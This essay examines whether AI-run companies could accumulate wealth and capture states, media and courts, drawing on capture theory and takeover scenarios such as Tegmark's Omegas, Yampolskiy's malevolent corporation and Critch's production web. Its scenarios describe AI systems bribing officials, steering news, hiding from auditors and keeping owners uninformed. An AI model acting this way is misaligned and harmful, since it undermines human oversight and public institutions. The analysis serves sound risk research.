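# Companies run by AI: could they grow rich and capture governments, media and courts?

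## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

An AI-run firm is a business in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes both the everyday and the strategic decisions, whoever owns it. Some writers fear that such firms would grow rich and use their wealth to corrupt governments, the press and the courts. An AI manager does not sleep, can record every transaction, and picks whichever option scores best against its goal, so these writers expect it to run a business more cheaply than people can. A firm that out-earns its rivals year after year builds up money, and money has often bought political favours.

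The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a version of this argument in 2018, and *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) gives a more recent one. Davis, who teaches business and sociology at the University of Michigan, expects a zero-person "algorithmic corporation" that would pay workers and suppliers as little as possible and charge customers as much as possible. He also thinks governments could prevent this with labour, antitrust and company law.

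Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries about the people who own and control AI. In his scenario, governments are desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals, so they give AI developers their own legal regime. The developers absorb energy, logistics and other industries, and can eventually punish a country by cutting off essential software. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with terrible consequences, and says it depends on how much protection from competition the leading developers have.

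### Three kinds of firm

The phrase "AI-driven corporation" is ambiguous and fits both of these stories. It can mean an AI-run firm, an AI company (a business that people manage and that develops or sells AI), or an ordinary business that uses AI in its work.

Evidence about one of these kinds of company rarely applies to another. DoorDash, the American delivery platform, is an ordinary business that uses algorithms. Davis counts 23,700 employees and eight million drivers on contract, and says that software hires, pays and dismisses drivers on platforms like this one without human managers. Software can therefore manage labour on an enormous scale, but this doesn't show that it could run DoorDash, whose human executives still choose the markets and decide whom to lobby. Most of Davis's evidence is of this kind, so his article is good on what algorithms do inside firms run by people but much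 weaker on firms without people.

An AI company's profits also don't show that a business run by AI can make money. If an AI system runs a shop at a loss, the company that supplies the model still collects its fee for each unit of text the system reads and writes. When an AI company gives money to a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates), human executives have made that choice, so the gift is evidence about what money from AI can do in politics but not about what an AI manager would do with a budget.

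An AI agent is an AI model that has tools, a goal and permission to take many steps without anyone approving each one. An AI-run firm would have one or more agents in charge. A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts and sue, such as a human being or a company. Software is not a legal person, but it might control one. Davis cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who calls a company controlled by an algorithm an "algorithmic entity" and argues that the algorithm could exercise the company's rights, including the right to spend money on political campaigns.

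An older line of thought holds that corporations are themselves artificial agents. *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) describes modern states and corporations as built by people, superhuman in their powers and lacking a conscience. If this is right, humanity has lived alongside powerful artificial firms for a couple of centuries, which a reader can take as a warning or as a comfort. The comparison cannot settle which, because, as Runciman says, states and corporations have so far not fully escaped their "human origins and make-up". A company that bribes a minister has needed people to approve the payment, deliver it and keep quiet, and any of them could refuse or talk. It is disputed whether a firm without those people would be more dangerous or merely less competent.

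### Five links

The claim is a chain, and it helps to take it apart. Each link below needs its own evidence.

| Link | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: an AI system can run a whole firm | AI-run firms trade in real markets for years and nobody has to rescue them | AI managers go on needing human rescue even as the models improve |
| Profit advantage: the firm earns more than its rivals | AI-run firms out-earn people-run firms in the same market, after paying for the AI | Firms that keep human managers and buy the same AI do as well or better |
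| Retained wealth: the money stays under the AI system's control | An AI system holds and reinvests large sums that no person can withdraw | Owners, creditors or suppliers draw off the surplus, or can replace the manager at will |
| Influence: the wealth buys a hearing | Spending by the firm gets it access to officials, editors or judges that others lack | The spending gets it no more access than anyone else has |
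| Capture: the influence bends decisions | An institution's decisions move steadily away from the public interest because of what the firm did | Decisions stay where they would have been without the firm |

An argument with this many steps is less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the previous one held (an invented figure), the chance of all five holding would be about 17 per cent. But Carvalho's version skips most of the early steps, because an AI company already has competent managers and controls its own money. For AI companies, the argument is therefore mainly about profit, influence and capture.

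Some of the evidence also goes out of date faster than the rest. When an experiment with an AI manager fails, we learn something about that year's model but not much about its successor two years later. Evidence about how money influences legislators or judges stays useful for decades, because the institutions change slowly.

### Bribery, capture and institutional corruption

Capture is the steady bending of a public institution's decisions towards a private interest and away from the public one. The simple way to produce it is bribery, in which an official takes a private benefit in exchange for a decision, but threats, lobbying or long acquaintance can produce it too. The law-journal article *Regulatory Capture* uses the term more narrowly, classing bribes, threats and promises of jobs as corruption and keeping "capture" for something subtler. The wider sense is more useful here because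 the claim is about what happens to institutions, whatever the means.

Much of the modern debate goes back to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the rules operate mainly for its benefit. Only the state has the power to coerce, and Stigler listed four things an industry may want from it: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing. He expected industries to prefer entry control to cash, because cash would attract new firms that would take a share of it. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

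On this theory, a rich AI-run firm would want its government to keep competitors out, above all if those competitors could rent the same AI. But Stigler also saw limits to what money can get from government. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market. *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, a chapter by Carrigan and Coglianese, lists campaign money, jobs and help in getting out the vote among the things businesses offer politicians. An AI-run firm with no staff might be at a further disadvantage, since it would have to buy that help from outside.

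Stigler's evidence gave his thesis only limited support. He found that American states set tighter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains, and he took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese report another possible explanation. Sparsely populated states have long railway hauls, and they also have fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature acting in the public interest might have set the same limits. They add that the sweeping deregulation of American airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article was hard to reconcile with his thesis.

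State capture happens at a higher level, where laws are made. Hellman and Kaufmann developed the concept for the former Soviet bloc, as they recall in *State Capture in Transition*, their submission to South Africa's commission of inquiry into state capture. They distinguished administrative corruption, where a firm pays officials to bend the way they apply a rule, from state capture, where a firm pays to shape the rule. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the bribe. Their original definition covered only illicit payments, but they now accept that much state capture is legal, because the people who benefit help decide what is legal. Ismail (2025) describes how use of the term has shifted further, towards close collusion between a country's executive and a narrow elite, usually of wealthy businesspeople.

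Hellman and Kaufmann's 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries identified "captor firms", which had paid officials to influence laws or rules. In countries where capture was common, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms, but business as a whole grew less than half as fast as in low-capture countries. Where capture was rare, captor firms gained little. The survey cannot show whether the payments caused the growth, since fast-growing firms also have more to spend on officials. Still, the pattern suggests that how much firms gain from corruption depends heavily on the country, and that where they do gain, influence and wealth may reinforce each other.

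All of this is about laws and regulations, but a newspaper makes neither, and a judge may favour a litigant without any policy changing. Institutional corruption is a better concept for such cases. It means influence, often legal, that diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens the trust it needs. Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, bases his account on the Keating Five, five US senators who had taken campaign money from Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan businessman, and improperly pressed regulators to help him. Senators have to raise campaign money, and helping constituents is part of their job. At least some of the five did not seem to have a bribe-taker's motives.

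Thompson, a political theorist, distinguishes bribery from institutional corruption in three ways. First, a bribed official gains something personal, such as cash, while in institutional corruption the gain, such as campaign funds, is useful mainly for doing the job. Second, a briber gets an action, while a contributor gets access. Third, the gain and the favour are connected in bribery by a person's motive, and in institutional corruption by the arrangement's tendency to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures. Real cases often mix the two. The difference between access and action matters for the last two links of the chain, influence and capture. Thompson reports that studies of the US Congress have generally found no significant correlation between contributions and roll-call votes, but have found that big contributors get more access. This supports the influence link but leaves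 open whether capture occurs.

Lessig (2013), in *Institutional Corruption Defined*, compares institutional corruption to a magnet that pulls a compass needle away from north. He defines it as influence that is systemic (regular and predictable), strategic (someone uses it to cause the deviation), and legal or even ethical by current standards, and that makes the institution worse at its purpose. The influence is usually money, but Lessig, a law professor, thinks ideology can also corrupt a court. He doesn't consider such corruption always wrong. By his definition, *The Washington Post* "corrupted" the Nixon presidency, and he thinks it was right to.

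Thompson puts procedures before purpose because he doubts that anyone can determine an institution's purpose without first trusting the procedures by which people argue about it. The two approaches will mostly give the same answer for a court or a newspaper. They differ on a lobbyist who gives a politician no money yet sees him every week. Thompson can call that corrupting, but it is hard to fit under Lessig's narrower notion of "dependence corruption", which concerns officials who rely on the wrong people for support.

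### A test for capture

People allege capture far more often than they prove it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, since it would come to see things the railways' way. The letter proves only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted capture, but scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission.

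Carpenter and Moss set three conditions for a claim of capture. Whoever makes the claim should give an account of the public interest that is definite enough for evidence or argument to show it wrong. They should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they should show that the industry acted to bring about the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing only that the industry benefited, or only that it had a motive, is not enough. The standard is strict, and Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's own example, though even there the industry's part is hard to prove. They accept that they may miss some real capture, but think over-diagnosis is the more common error.

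The first condition is the most open to objection, since people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging it by the intent of statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. That standard works well for a regulator but badly once a firm has helped to write the statute, which is what state capture means.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that a regulation does, but the public is still better off with it than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it entirely. Carpenter and Moss call capture "corrosive" when firms use it to weaken rules or enforcement rather than to add rules.

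An invented example illustrates the test. A parliament orders its aviation agency to inspect delivery drones to reduce injuries from falling drones. Monthly inspections prevent injuries worth $100 million a year and cost $40 million, so the public gains $60 million a year. Over three years, the agency gradually cuts inspections to one a year. This prevents injuries worth $30 million and costs $10 million, so the public's annual gain falls to $20 million. The largest drone operator, an AI-run firm, saves a lot of money.

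The statute describes the public interest, and the fall in the public's net benefit from $60 million to $20 million is the shift away from it. So far, though, an accuser can show only that the firm benefited. The agency may have cut inspections because it lost half its inspectors in a budget cut. Suppose investigators then find logs in which the AI manager sets fewer inspections as a goal, drafts the new timetable and plans a lawsuit in case the agency resists, and they find that officials adopted the draft almost word for word. The third condition now looks satisfied too. The capture is weak, because the inspections still leave the public $20 million better off. If the firm next persuades the agency to refuse licences to newcomers, and the lost competition costs customers $45 million a year, the public ends up $25 million worse off and the capture is strong.

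If the agency had kept up its monthly inspections, there would be no capture. There might still be institutional corruption in Thompson's sense if the firm had been giving the agency free software and holding private weekly meetings with it that no rival could get.

Carpenter and Moss had human managers in mind when they wrote about intent. For an AI manager, the nearest equivalent an outsider could find is a record of its goals and plans. Keeping every record is supposed to make AI-run firms formidable, but those records could also be used as evidence against them. An AI manager may leave a transcript of the kind of decision that a human board could reach in an unrecorded conversation. The transcript helps a court only if the court can obtain it and the reasons written there are the ones that actually drove the decision.

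## Scenarios in which automated companies take power

No AI-run firm has captured a government, so the fullest accounts of how one might do it are scenarios. A scenario is weak evidence that something will happen, because its author can make every step succeed. It is more useful for showing which steps the author can argue for and which are assumptions. In some scenarios somebody sets out to take power, while in others people lose power without anyone trying to take it.

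### Takeover by design

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, begins his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with the tale of the Omega Team. Nautilus reprinted it as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas are a secretive group inside a technology company. They build Prometheus, an AI that is best at programming other AI systems, and one Friday morning they let it start redesigning itself. By nightfall it is good enough to earn money. Under thousands of false names, the team uses it to do jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where customers pay people for small tasks such as transcribing recordings. Every dollar the team spends on rented computers brings in more than two, and since customers pay after about eight hours, the money doubles three times a day. The Omegas cap their earnings at about $1 million a day to avoid attracting attention.

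The Omegas next need a business that Prometheus cannot use to escape. Computer games would pay well, but game code runs on players' machines, and the team fears that Prometheus would use it to spread across the internet. Films carry no such risk, so the team launches an animation company, which takes in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months. Later, the team secretly controls firms that make batteries, drugs and robots.

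The Omegas use this money to gain power in several ways at once. They run free news channels at a deliberate loss, which first win viewers' trust and start to persuade them only about two years after Prometheus's launch. Their companies hire many of the workers who lost their jobs to the new technology, and local politicians get donations and a share of the credit. Prometheus advises on whom to bribe and selects candidates, who win elections on a programme of tax cuts, free trade and smaller government. This programme weakens every rival centre of power. In the end, an alliance of the Omegas' companies does most of what governments used to do.

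People stay in control throughout Tegmark's story. The Omegas make the decisions based on Prometheus's plans, so their business falls somewhere between an AI-run firm and an ordinary firm with an extraordinary adviser. The ambition is also the Omegas', so the story does not need to explain why Prometheus wants anything. *How AI could run the world* (2018), a piece on the commentary site Mind Matters, objects that Tegmark never explains this.

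The profit advantage is a bigger weakness. Tegmark attributes it to an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own design faster and faster, and nobody else in the story has anything like Prometheus. If a few competitors did, they would make equally good films and the Omegas' profits would shrink. Tegmark also assumes that lawyers, spokespeople and data-centre staff around the world never discover whom they work for. He argues for the influence and capture links in far more detail, and they depend less on exotic technology. A rich owner willing to lose money on a news channel for years could try the same thing today.

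Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, starts from a legal method, described by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, that might put software in charge of a company with no human members. The software would not need any minimum level of intelligence, and whoever sets up the company could give it any goal, from spreading a religion to making paperclips. Yampolskiy's worst case is a "malevolent corporation" that aims to subjugate or exterminate humanity through legal means and political influence.

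This company would make money by predatory pricing (selling so cheaply that competitors close), by using machines that need no wages, and by frauds such as inventing billions of users and charging advertisers for them. It could also let its money grow, since Yampolskiy estimates that $1 million would become $1.6 trillion in 150 years. It would then buy politicians with donations or bribes, and break laws and pay the fines. Its politicians might impeach a president or help put figureheads on the Supreme Court who would extend the rights of corporations and AI systems. Hellman and Kaufmann would call this state capture, because the company would be shaping the rules.

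Yampolskiy adds some ways to misuse the law. Because a company can create other companies, it could set up a "suicidal" subsidiary to commit an offence and then dissolve it, so that nobody is left to punish. It could overwhelm opponents with frivolous lawsuits, much as hackers overload a website with requests. It could also look for offences people have committed, such as speeding or tax evasion, and threaten to take them to court.

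Yampolskiy's set-up best supports the claim that the company would retain its wealth, since a company without members has no owner to take the money out. He spends more time on deterrence, quoting LoPucki at length. LoPucki points out that a government can jail the person who controls a criminal company but cannot jail an algorithm, and that if copies of the algorithm ran companies in three countries, a court order against one would not affect the others. Yampolskiy relies mostly on the AI being superintelligent to support his claims about autonomy and profit advantage. He lists ways the company could gain influence and capture institutions, but does not show that it would.

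The political step also rests partly on a mistake about the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United*, which Yampolskiy says permits unrestricted corporate donations to politicians. The ruling let corporations spend independently of candidates, but it left in place the federal ban on corporate donations to candidates. His company would have to go through a super PAC or break the law.

A company run by AI cannot go to prison, but it can be fined, and it can do very little without money. A fine larger than the gain from an offence should deter an AI manager at least as well as a human one, provided the manager calculates both correctly. A company could avoid the fine by using a "suicidal subsidiary", which commits the offence and goes bankrupt when punished, but this works only as long as courts refuse to hold the parent company liable.

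### Drift without a culprit

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which competition leads companies to automate, without anyone plotting it. Competing software companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job. Firms that hold back lose ground to their competitors, so the software replaces managers, sometimes even chief executives, and within a few years software and robots replace almost everyone else. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another, and Critch calls the result the "production web".

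In the story, people benefit at first because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Antitrust policy fails as a safeguard because it depends on evidence of harm to consumers, and nobody can show any. The companies deal with each other so fast that they abandon banks for digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only placating it. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to switch them off. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

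Critch then changes the details. In one variant, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies. Those countries boom, and the stricter ones either follow or lose importance. His point is that the ending is the same each time. He describes the competitive pressure to produce as a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues no matter who performs each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different moments, and if one wanders off, the group keeps going and the straggler catches up.

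Critch argues, reasonably, that competition would spread automation, but he assumes that software can run a whole firm. His story hardly relies on companies seeking influence, since none of them bribes or lobbies anyone. They become powerful because people need what they make.

Other AI safety researchers found the companies' behaviour puzzling. If an AI manager served its shareholders, they asked, why wouldn't it warn the board about what was coming, and why would it go on building factories when the shareholders needed food? Critch answered that the board would have told the AI manager to stop checking in, because the meetings made the company slower than its competitors. The boards would all prefer to slow down together, but they fail to reach an agreement. This explains how owners could lose track of their companies, but it explains less convincingly why they would never check on them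 again once food became scarce. For that, Critch has to rely on the companies having become too entangled with daily life to stop.

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from the economy to culture and the state. They think institutions serve people partly because those institutions need them. A government whose revenue comes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens once machines do the work better, even if everyone can still vote. The pressures also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers have a motive to push governments and public opinion towards further replacement, and their growing profits give them the means.

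Kulveit and his co-authors compare this with oil-dependent states. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) develops the comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as "rentier states", which earn most of their income from oil and not from their citizens' labour. A government that raises most of its revenue from wages has to listen to strikers, because a general strike would hurt it badly. If five AI companies paid 80 per cent of its taxes instead, a strike would cost it little, but it would be alarmed if one of the five threatened to move abroad, so that company could get a hearing without bribing anyone.

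Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so a country's institutions when the money arrives seem to matter a good deal. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, which people in this scenario would stop doing. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have a plausible case for influence and capture, provided AI outperforms people across almost the whole economy. Their critics have focused on retained wealth, because it's unclear why the money would leave human hands.

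### Capture without intent

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, an accuser must define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry acted to cause that shift. The takeover stories easily meet the last condition. Prometheus gives the Omegas a detailed plan in its first week, and an investigator who found it would need little other evidence to meet that condition.

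The public interest is harder to identify in Tegmark's story, where polls repeatedly find that most voters think their lives are improving, so an accuser who relied on results alone might struggle. Thompson's focus on procedures works better here, because if a hidden group picks the candidates and controls the news, the election has failed as a procedure even if the winners govern well.

The production web presents the opposite difficulty. Breathable air is a definite public interest, and policy in the story plainly moves away from protecting it. But in the variant with competing countries, governments loosen their rules because other governments have done so, and no company need have asked them to. On a strict reading of the test, there has been no capture, although the public has lost as much as it could have under a captured regulator. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to Critch's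 post and commented on it as tkgilbert, says that in such cases the structure of the market explains more than the conduct of particular firms. He would look at whether there are monopolies or unions, and at whether regulatory capture is likely.

One could repair the test by still requiring causation but no longer requiring purpose. For example, a country might get 40 per cent of its taxes from automated companies and require that auditors be able to read their accounts. If a neighbouring country abolished its version of the rule, officials might abolish theirs too for fear that the companies would leave, even though no company had said anything. If the officials would have kept the rule had the country not depended on those companies, the dependence caused the change. It seems reasonable to call this capture without intent. Thompson's account allows for it because he considers the tendency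 of an arrangement as well as motives, but Lessig's allows for it less, since he requires that someone use the influence strategically.

The looser test, which drops the requirement of purpose, might count a government as captured when it cuts business taxes to attract factories with its voters' approval. Few people would call that capture, and Carpenter and Moss already think that scholars diagnose capture too often. Anyone who uses this test should therefore make the other conditions stricter, and require evidence that neither voters nor the legislature freely chose the new policy.

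In a middle case, an AI-run firm might lobby against one inspection rule this year and another the next, each time to save money, with no plan to weaken the state. The original test could identify each of these efforts as capture, but it would miss the combined effect of thousands of firms doing the same. Prosecutors could pursue a firm that paid a bribe, but they would have nobody to charge for the gradual weakening of the state. This is why Critch wants measures that reduce competitive pressure, as well as AI systems that care about human survival.

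### Could people still intervene?

The main economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and his colleagues, is that people who stop earning wages can still own things. If AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from ever more copies might drive those wages down to little more than the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest at more than 50 per cent.

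The author accepts that most of this wealth might go to a small fraction of people. The notes are about whether everyone, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, would lose power. The author doubts this would happen if the technical problem of alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) had been solved. They guess that such an outcome is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power in a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They are more worried about AI-only companies that can own property and lobby the state. Without strong evidence that the AI is well aligned, they would want a human to ultimately own the company.

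Kulveit replied below the notes that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so someone who lives on shares instead of wages depends on the state even more. He added that money can be collected in a person's name without that person having much say over it. Britain's tax office, for example, still collects revenue for His Majesty, but the monarch, who once had a lot of say over how it was spent, now has almost none. Another reader objected that British kings did not lose their power so quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was deposed. If that reading is right, formal owners are hard to push aside without force, and the danger looks more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual loss of power.

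They also disagreed about culture, which bears on whether a firm could capture the media. According to the notes, people with money decide what they watch and read, so they could turn away from material that harms them. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence right-wing political debate in the United States. Tegmark's Omegas also use media to shape what people want, and they have far more money.

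Voters are another possible check. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a form of AI-run corporation called the "A-corp", answers the fear of disempowerment by arguing that governments can tax these corporations and redistribute the money, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Yampolskiy had already dismissed laws that cap wealth, which he thought had no chance of passing. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes much further and calls it "simply delusional" to expect democratic institutions to restrain the power of AI and the companies behind it. On this view, a democratic state that leaves economic power alone is working normally. That seems too strong, since the deregulation of American airlines and trucking is hard to reconcile with the idea that industries always control their regulators.

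Taxing AI is supposed to keep people fed and governments strong, but a government that depends on AI taxes, like one that depends on oil, has less need of its citizens. Supporters of the tax don't fully answer this problem. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes passing the tax early, while governments still need their citizens. This would help if the law also gave people a claim on the money that later governments found hard to remove. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains a version of this idea, in which everyone receives capital from AI taxes, must invest it, and can spend only the yearly income. People would then have their own income, although a court or parliament would still have to protect it.

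Regulators could use AI too. The same notes suggest that truthful AI advisers would warn leaders about dangerous policies, that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests, and that a slow decline would leave time to respond as problems appeared. This is a good answer to Yampolskiy's scenario, in which a tireless litigant faces no comparable opponent. It is less reassuring about the production web, where people act only after they have become dependent. The notes also raise the possibility that companies would stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad. Kulveit asked whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the institution, officials might end up rubber-stamping its decisions, and if it served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship.

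It is uncertain whether many AI systems would act together. Tegmark avoids the question by having only one Prometheus, and Yampolskiy can have one program copy itself. Separate firms with separate AI managers would often want opposite things from a government, so their lobbying might partly cancel out. Critch's companies don't need to conspire, because the same competitive pressure pushes them all in the same direction. Firms could also go wrong together because they rent the same models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites figures from 2025 in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through paid software connections, and warns that failures at these suppliers could spread to a large number of companies. The figure covers ordinary businesses that use AI, not firms that AI runs. But if AI-run firms bought from the same few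 suppliers, a fault that made one manager too willing to bribe officials could turn up in thousands of others.

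## Would an automated firm outgrow its rivals?

Most of the scenarios assume that a firm run by AI would earn more than its rivals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tries to explain why in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines a company in which AI does every job, from engineer to chief executive. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do basically anything a person can do at work, so he is describing a possible future, not the AI managers a business can hire now. He is only 25 per cent sure that such firms will work roughly as he says.

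### How an AI workforce might win

The best-known advantage of an AI agent, and the one Patel cares about least, is that it can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as an employee on a 40-hour contract. Firms that need work done at night already hire extra shifts, so the gain is mainly in cost, and an agent costs money for every hour it runs. Ben Cera, whose company Polsia sells AI agents that set up and run small businesses, told Andrew Warner in *Is Polsia a $250M Scam?* that people who leave agents to work on their own report charges of about $100 a day. At that rate, $36,500 a year, a firm would save money if the agent did the work of four clerks, but could lose money if someone had to redo it.

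Copying matters far more in the essay. A company may spend years finding a single outstanding engineer. An AI engineer is expensive to train, but the company pays for the training once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. If the training cost $500 million and the company ran 100,000 copies, it would come to $5,000 per copy. Patel also imagines copying whole teams, so a small group that had worked well together could take on a thousand projects at once. Google's 30,000 middle managers could all be copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

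But rivals can run copies too. If anyone can rent the model that does the engineering, running 100,000 copies of it gives a firm no more of an advantage than having electricity. Patel expects that once labour is easy to copy, firms will protect themselves with knowledge and data specific to their industry, such as the millions of hours of driving on which Tesla trained its self-driving software. An established company already owns data like that, while a new AI-run firm would have to buy it or spend years collecting it.

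Companies also lose knowledge whenever an experienced employee leaves. Patel's firm never loses knowledge this way, because whatever one copy learns stays on file and can reach every other copy at once. But keeping a record is easier than recalling it when it matters. Suppose an AI purchasing manager is about to order cheap packaging. Three years earlier, another supplier's glue melted in a hot warehouse, and the complaint is still on file under a different product's name. Nothing in the new order mentions glue or heat, so the manager has no reason to search for it. An employee who had spent that summer apologising to customers would probably remember it unprompted. A broader search might find the complaint, but it might also return 200 old notes, some out of date. Patel assumes that his AI workers will properly consider every stored detail, but he offers no test of that assumption.

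The same assumption supports Patel's picture of a single AI at the top that learns from every customer conversation and engineering decision. A human chief executive sees only filtered reports, written by people who may have their own interests. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which whoever does the work (the agent) wants something different from whoever ordered it (the principal). Patel thinks the problem would disappear among an automated firm's workers because they would all pursue the same goal.

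*How to Count AIs* proposes AI-run corporations in which the AI manager would still have to audit its subordinate agents, review what it had delegated to them and test each new one, because a subordinate with different goals could spend the corporation's money on its own projects. Even copies of the same model could develop different goals once they did different jobs, since an agent's goals depend partly on its instructions and accumulated memories. Corporations that supervised badly would run out of money and computing power. Supervision would therefore remain a cost, although perhaps a smaller one than in a company of people.

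Patel himself expects the principal-agent problem to get worse in one place, between the company and its owners. The AI workers would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. This matters for the third link in the chain, retained wealth, because an AI manager trying to keep the surplus could more easily keep the owners uninformed.

An AI chief executive could also simulate decisions before making them, and Patel thinks it could be worth Google spending $100 billion a year on the computing. In his example, the AI considers how the US competition regulator would react if Google bought eBay. It simulates three years of the market, then uses five spare minutes to compare 1,000 other strategies. This helps only as far as the simulation resembles the real market. If the AI wrongly assumes that the regulator will do nothing, all 1,000 comparisons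 may contain the same error, and Google would still have to wait three years to see the real outcome. Patel accepts that a firm must judge its plans by actual profits and losses, and that a company that grows too large may lose touch with them.

For that reason he doesn't predict that one firm will absorb the whole economy, though he does expect firms to become much larger. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because organising work internally is often cheaper than arranging each piece of it on the market, so anything that makes internal coordination cheaper should let them grow. Patel adds an idea from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that excellent companies can't clone themselves and take over every industry because they are made of people, and nobody can copy people. An automated firm could copy its entire organisation into a hundred markets and keep the copies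 that made money.

### When copies share a mistake

A firm that copies a good manager also copies that manager's faults. Suppose a chain has 1,000 shops, each with a human manager who has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling for a fraudulent supplier. The chain should expect about ten losses a year and can plan for them. Now suppose copies of one AI manager run all the shops, with the same 1 per cent chance, and they all fall for the same tricks. In most years no shop loses anything, but about once a century all of them do. The average loss is the same, but the chain could survive ten losses every year and might not survive 1,000 at once.

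Shared faults also make checking less useful. If two people check invoices independently and each misses 10 per cent of the errors, together they miss 1 per cent. Two copies of an AI that overlook the same errors still miss 10 per cent. In practice, an automated firm's checkers would fall between the two, since it can give the copies different instructions or rent the second checker from another supplier.

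Cera's business provides a small example of this sameness. When Warner complained that Polsia's websites all looked alike, Cera agreed that the first versions do, and blamed the models from Anthropic and OpenAI for converging on one style when asked for a design. This does little harm in website design, but it could do much more if a thousand AI purchasing managers all favoured the same suppliers.

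Errors also add up over a long job, and running even a small shop takes thousands of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

This calculation somewhat understates the agent's chances, because it assumes that every error is fatal and that nobody catches any. The damage depends on which steps go wrong: a shop can correct a wrong price tomorrow, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster. If checks catch nine errors in ten, 99 per cent reliability works like 99.9 per cent, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises to about 90 per cent. A better model could bring the same improvement. Small gains in reliability can therefore make an unusable AI manager usable quite suddenly.

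### Who keeps the savings?

Suppose an accountancy firm spends $1 million a year on staff who do the books for small shops, and replaces them with AI agents that cost $300,000. If no other firm can do this, its annual profit rises by $700,000. If every rival can rent the same agents, one firm will cut its prices to win customers and the rest will have to follow, until most of the $700,000 has gone to the shops. If only one company supplies the agents, it can raise their price towards $1 million. The accountancy firm keeps the savings only while it has something its rivals cannot rent, or while they all agree to fix prices.

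A firm with a human chief executive could also rent AI agents as its workforce, which would give it most of the advantages Patel describes, including copied workers, complete records and simulated decisions. Removing the chief executive saves one salary and perhaps some time. To outgrow that competitor, the AI-run firm would have to make better top-level decisions, and this part of the argument has the least evidence.

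Polsia shows how the fees for running AI can use up the savings. It is an AI company managed by a person, but its customers' businesses come closer to being run by AI. CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report on the founder, whom it calls Ben Broca. He had gained 10,000 paying customers within months and was heading for about $10 million in revenue this year. He also admitted that he had long lost money on many customers' accounts because of the AI fees, and he eventually switched to free open-source models from China. In the interview with Warner, he said that he would go out of business very quickly if he did not keep cutting costs.

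The switch made him less dependent on expensive suppliers but gave him no lasting advantage, because his competitors can download the same models. CzechCrunch points out that when AI makes a complex product cheap to build, copying it is just as cheap.

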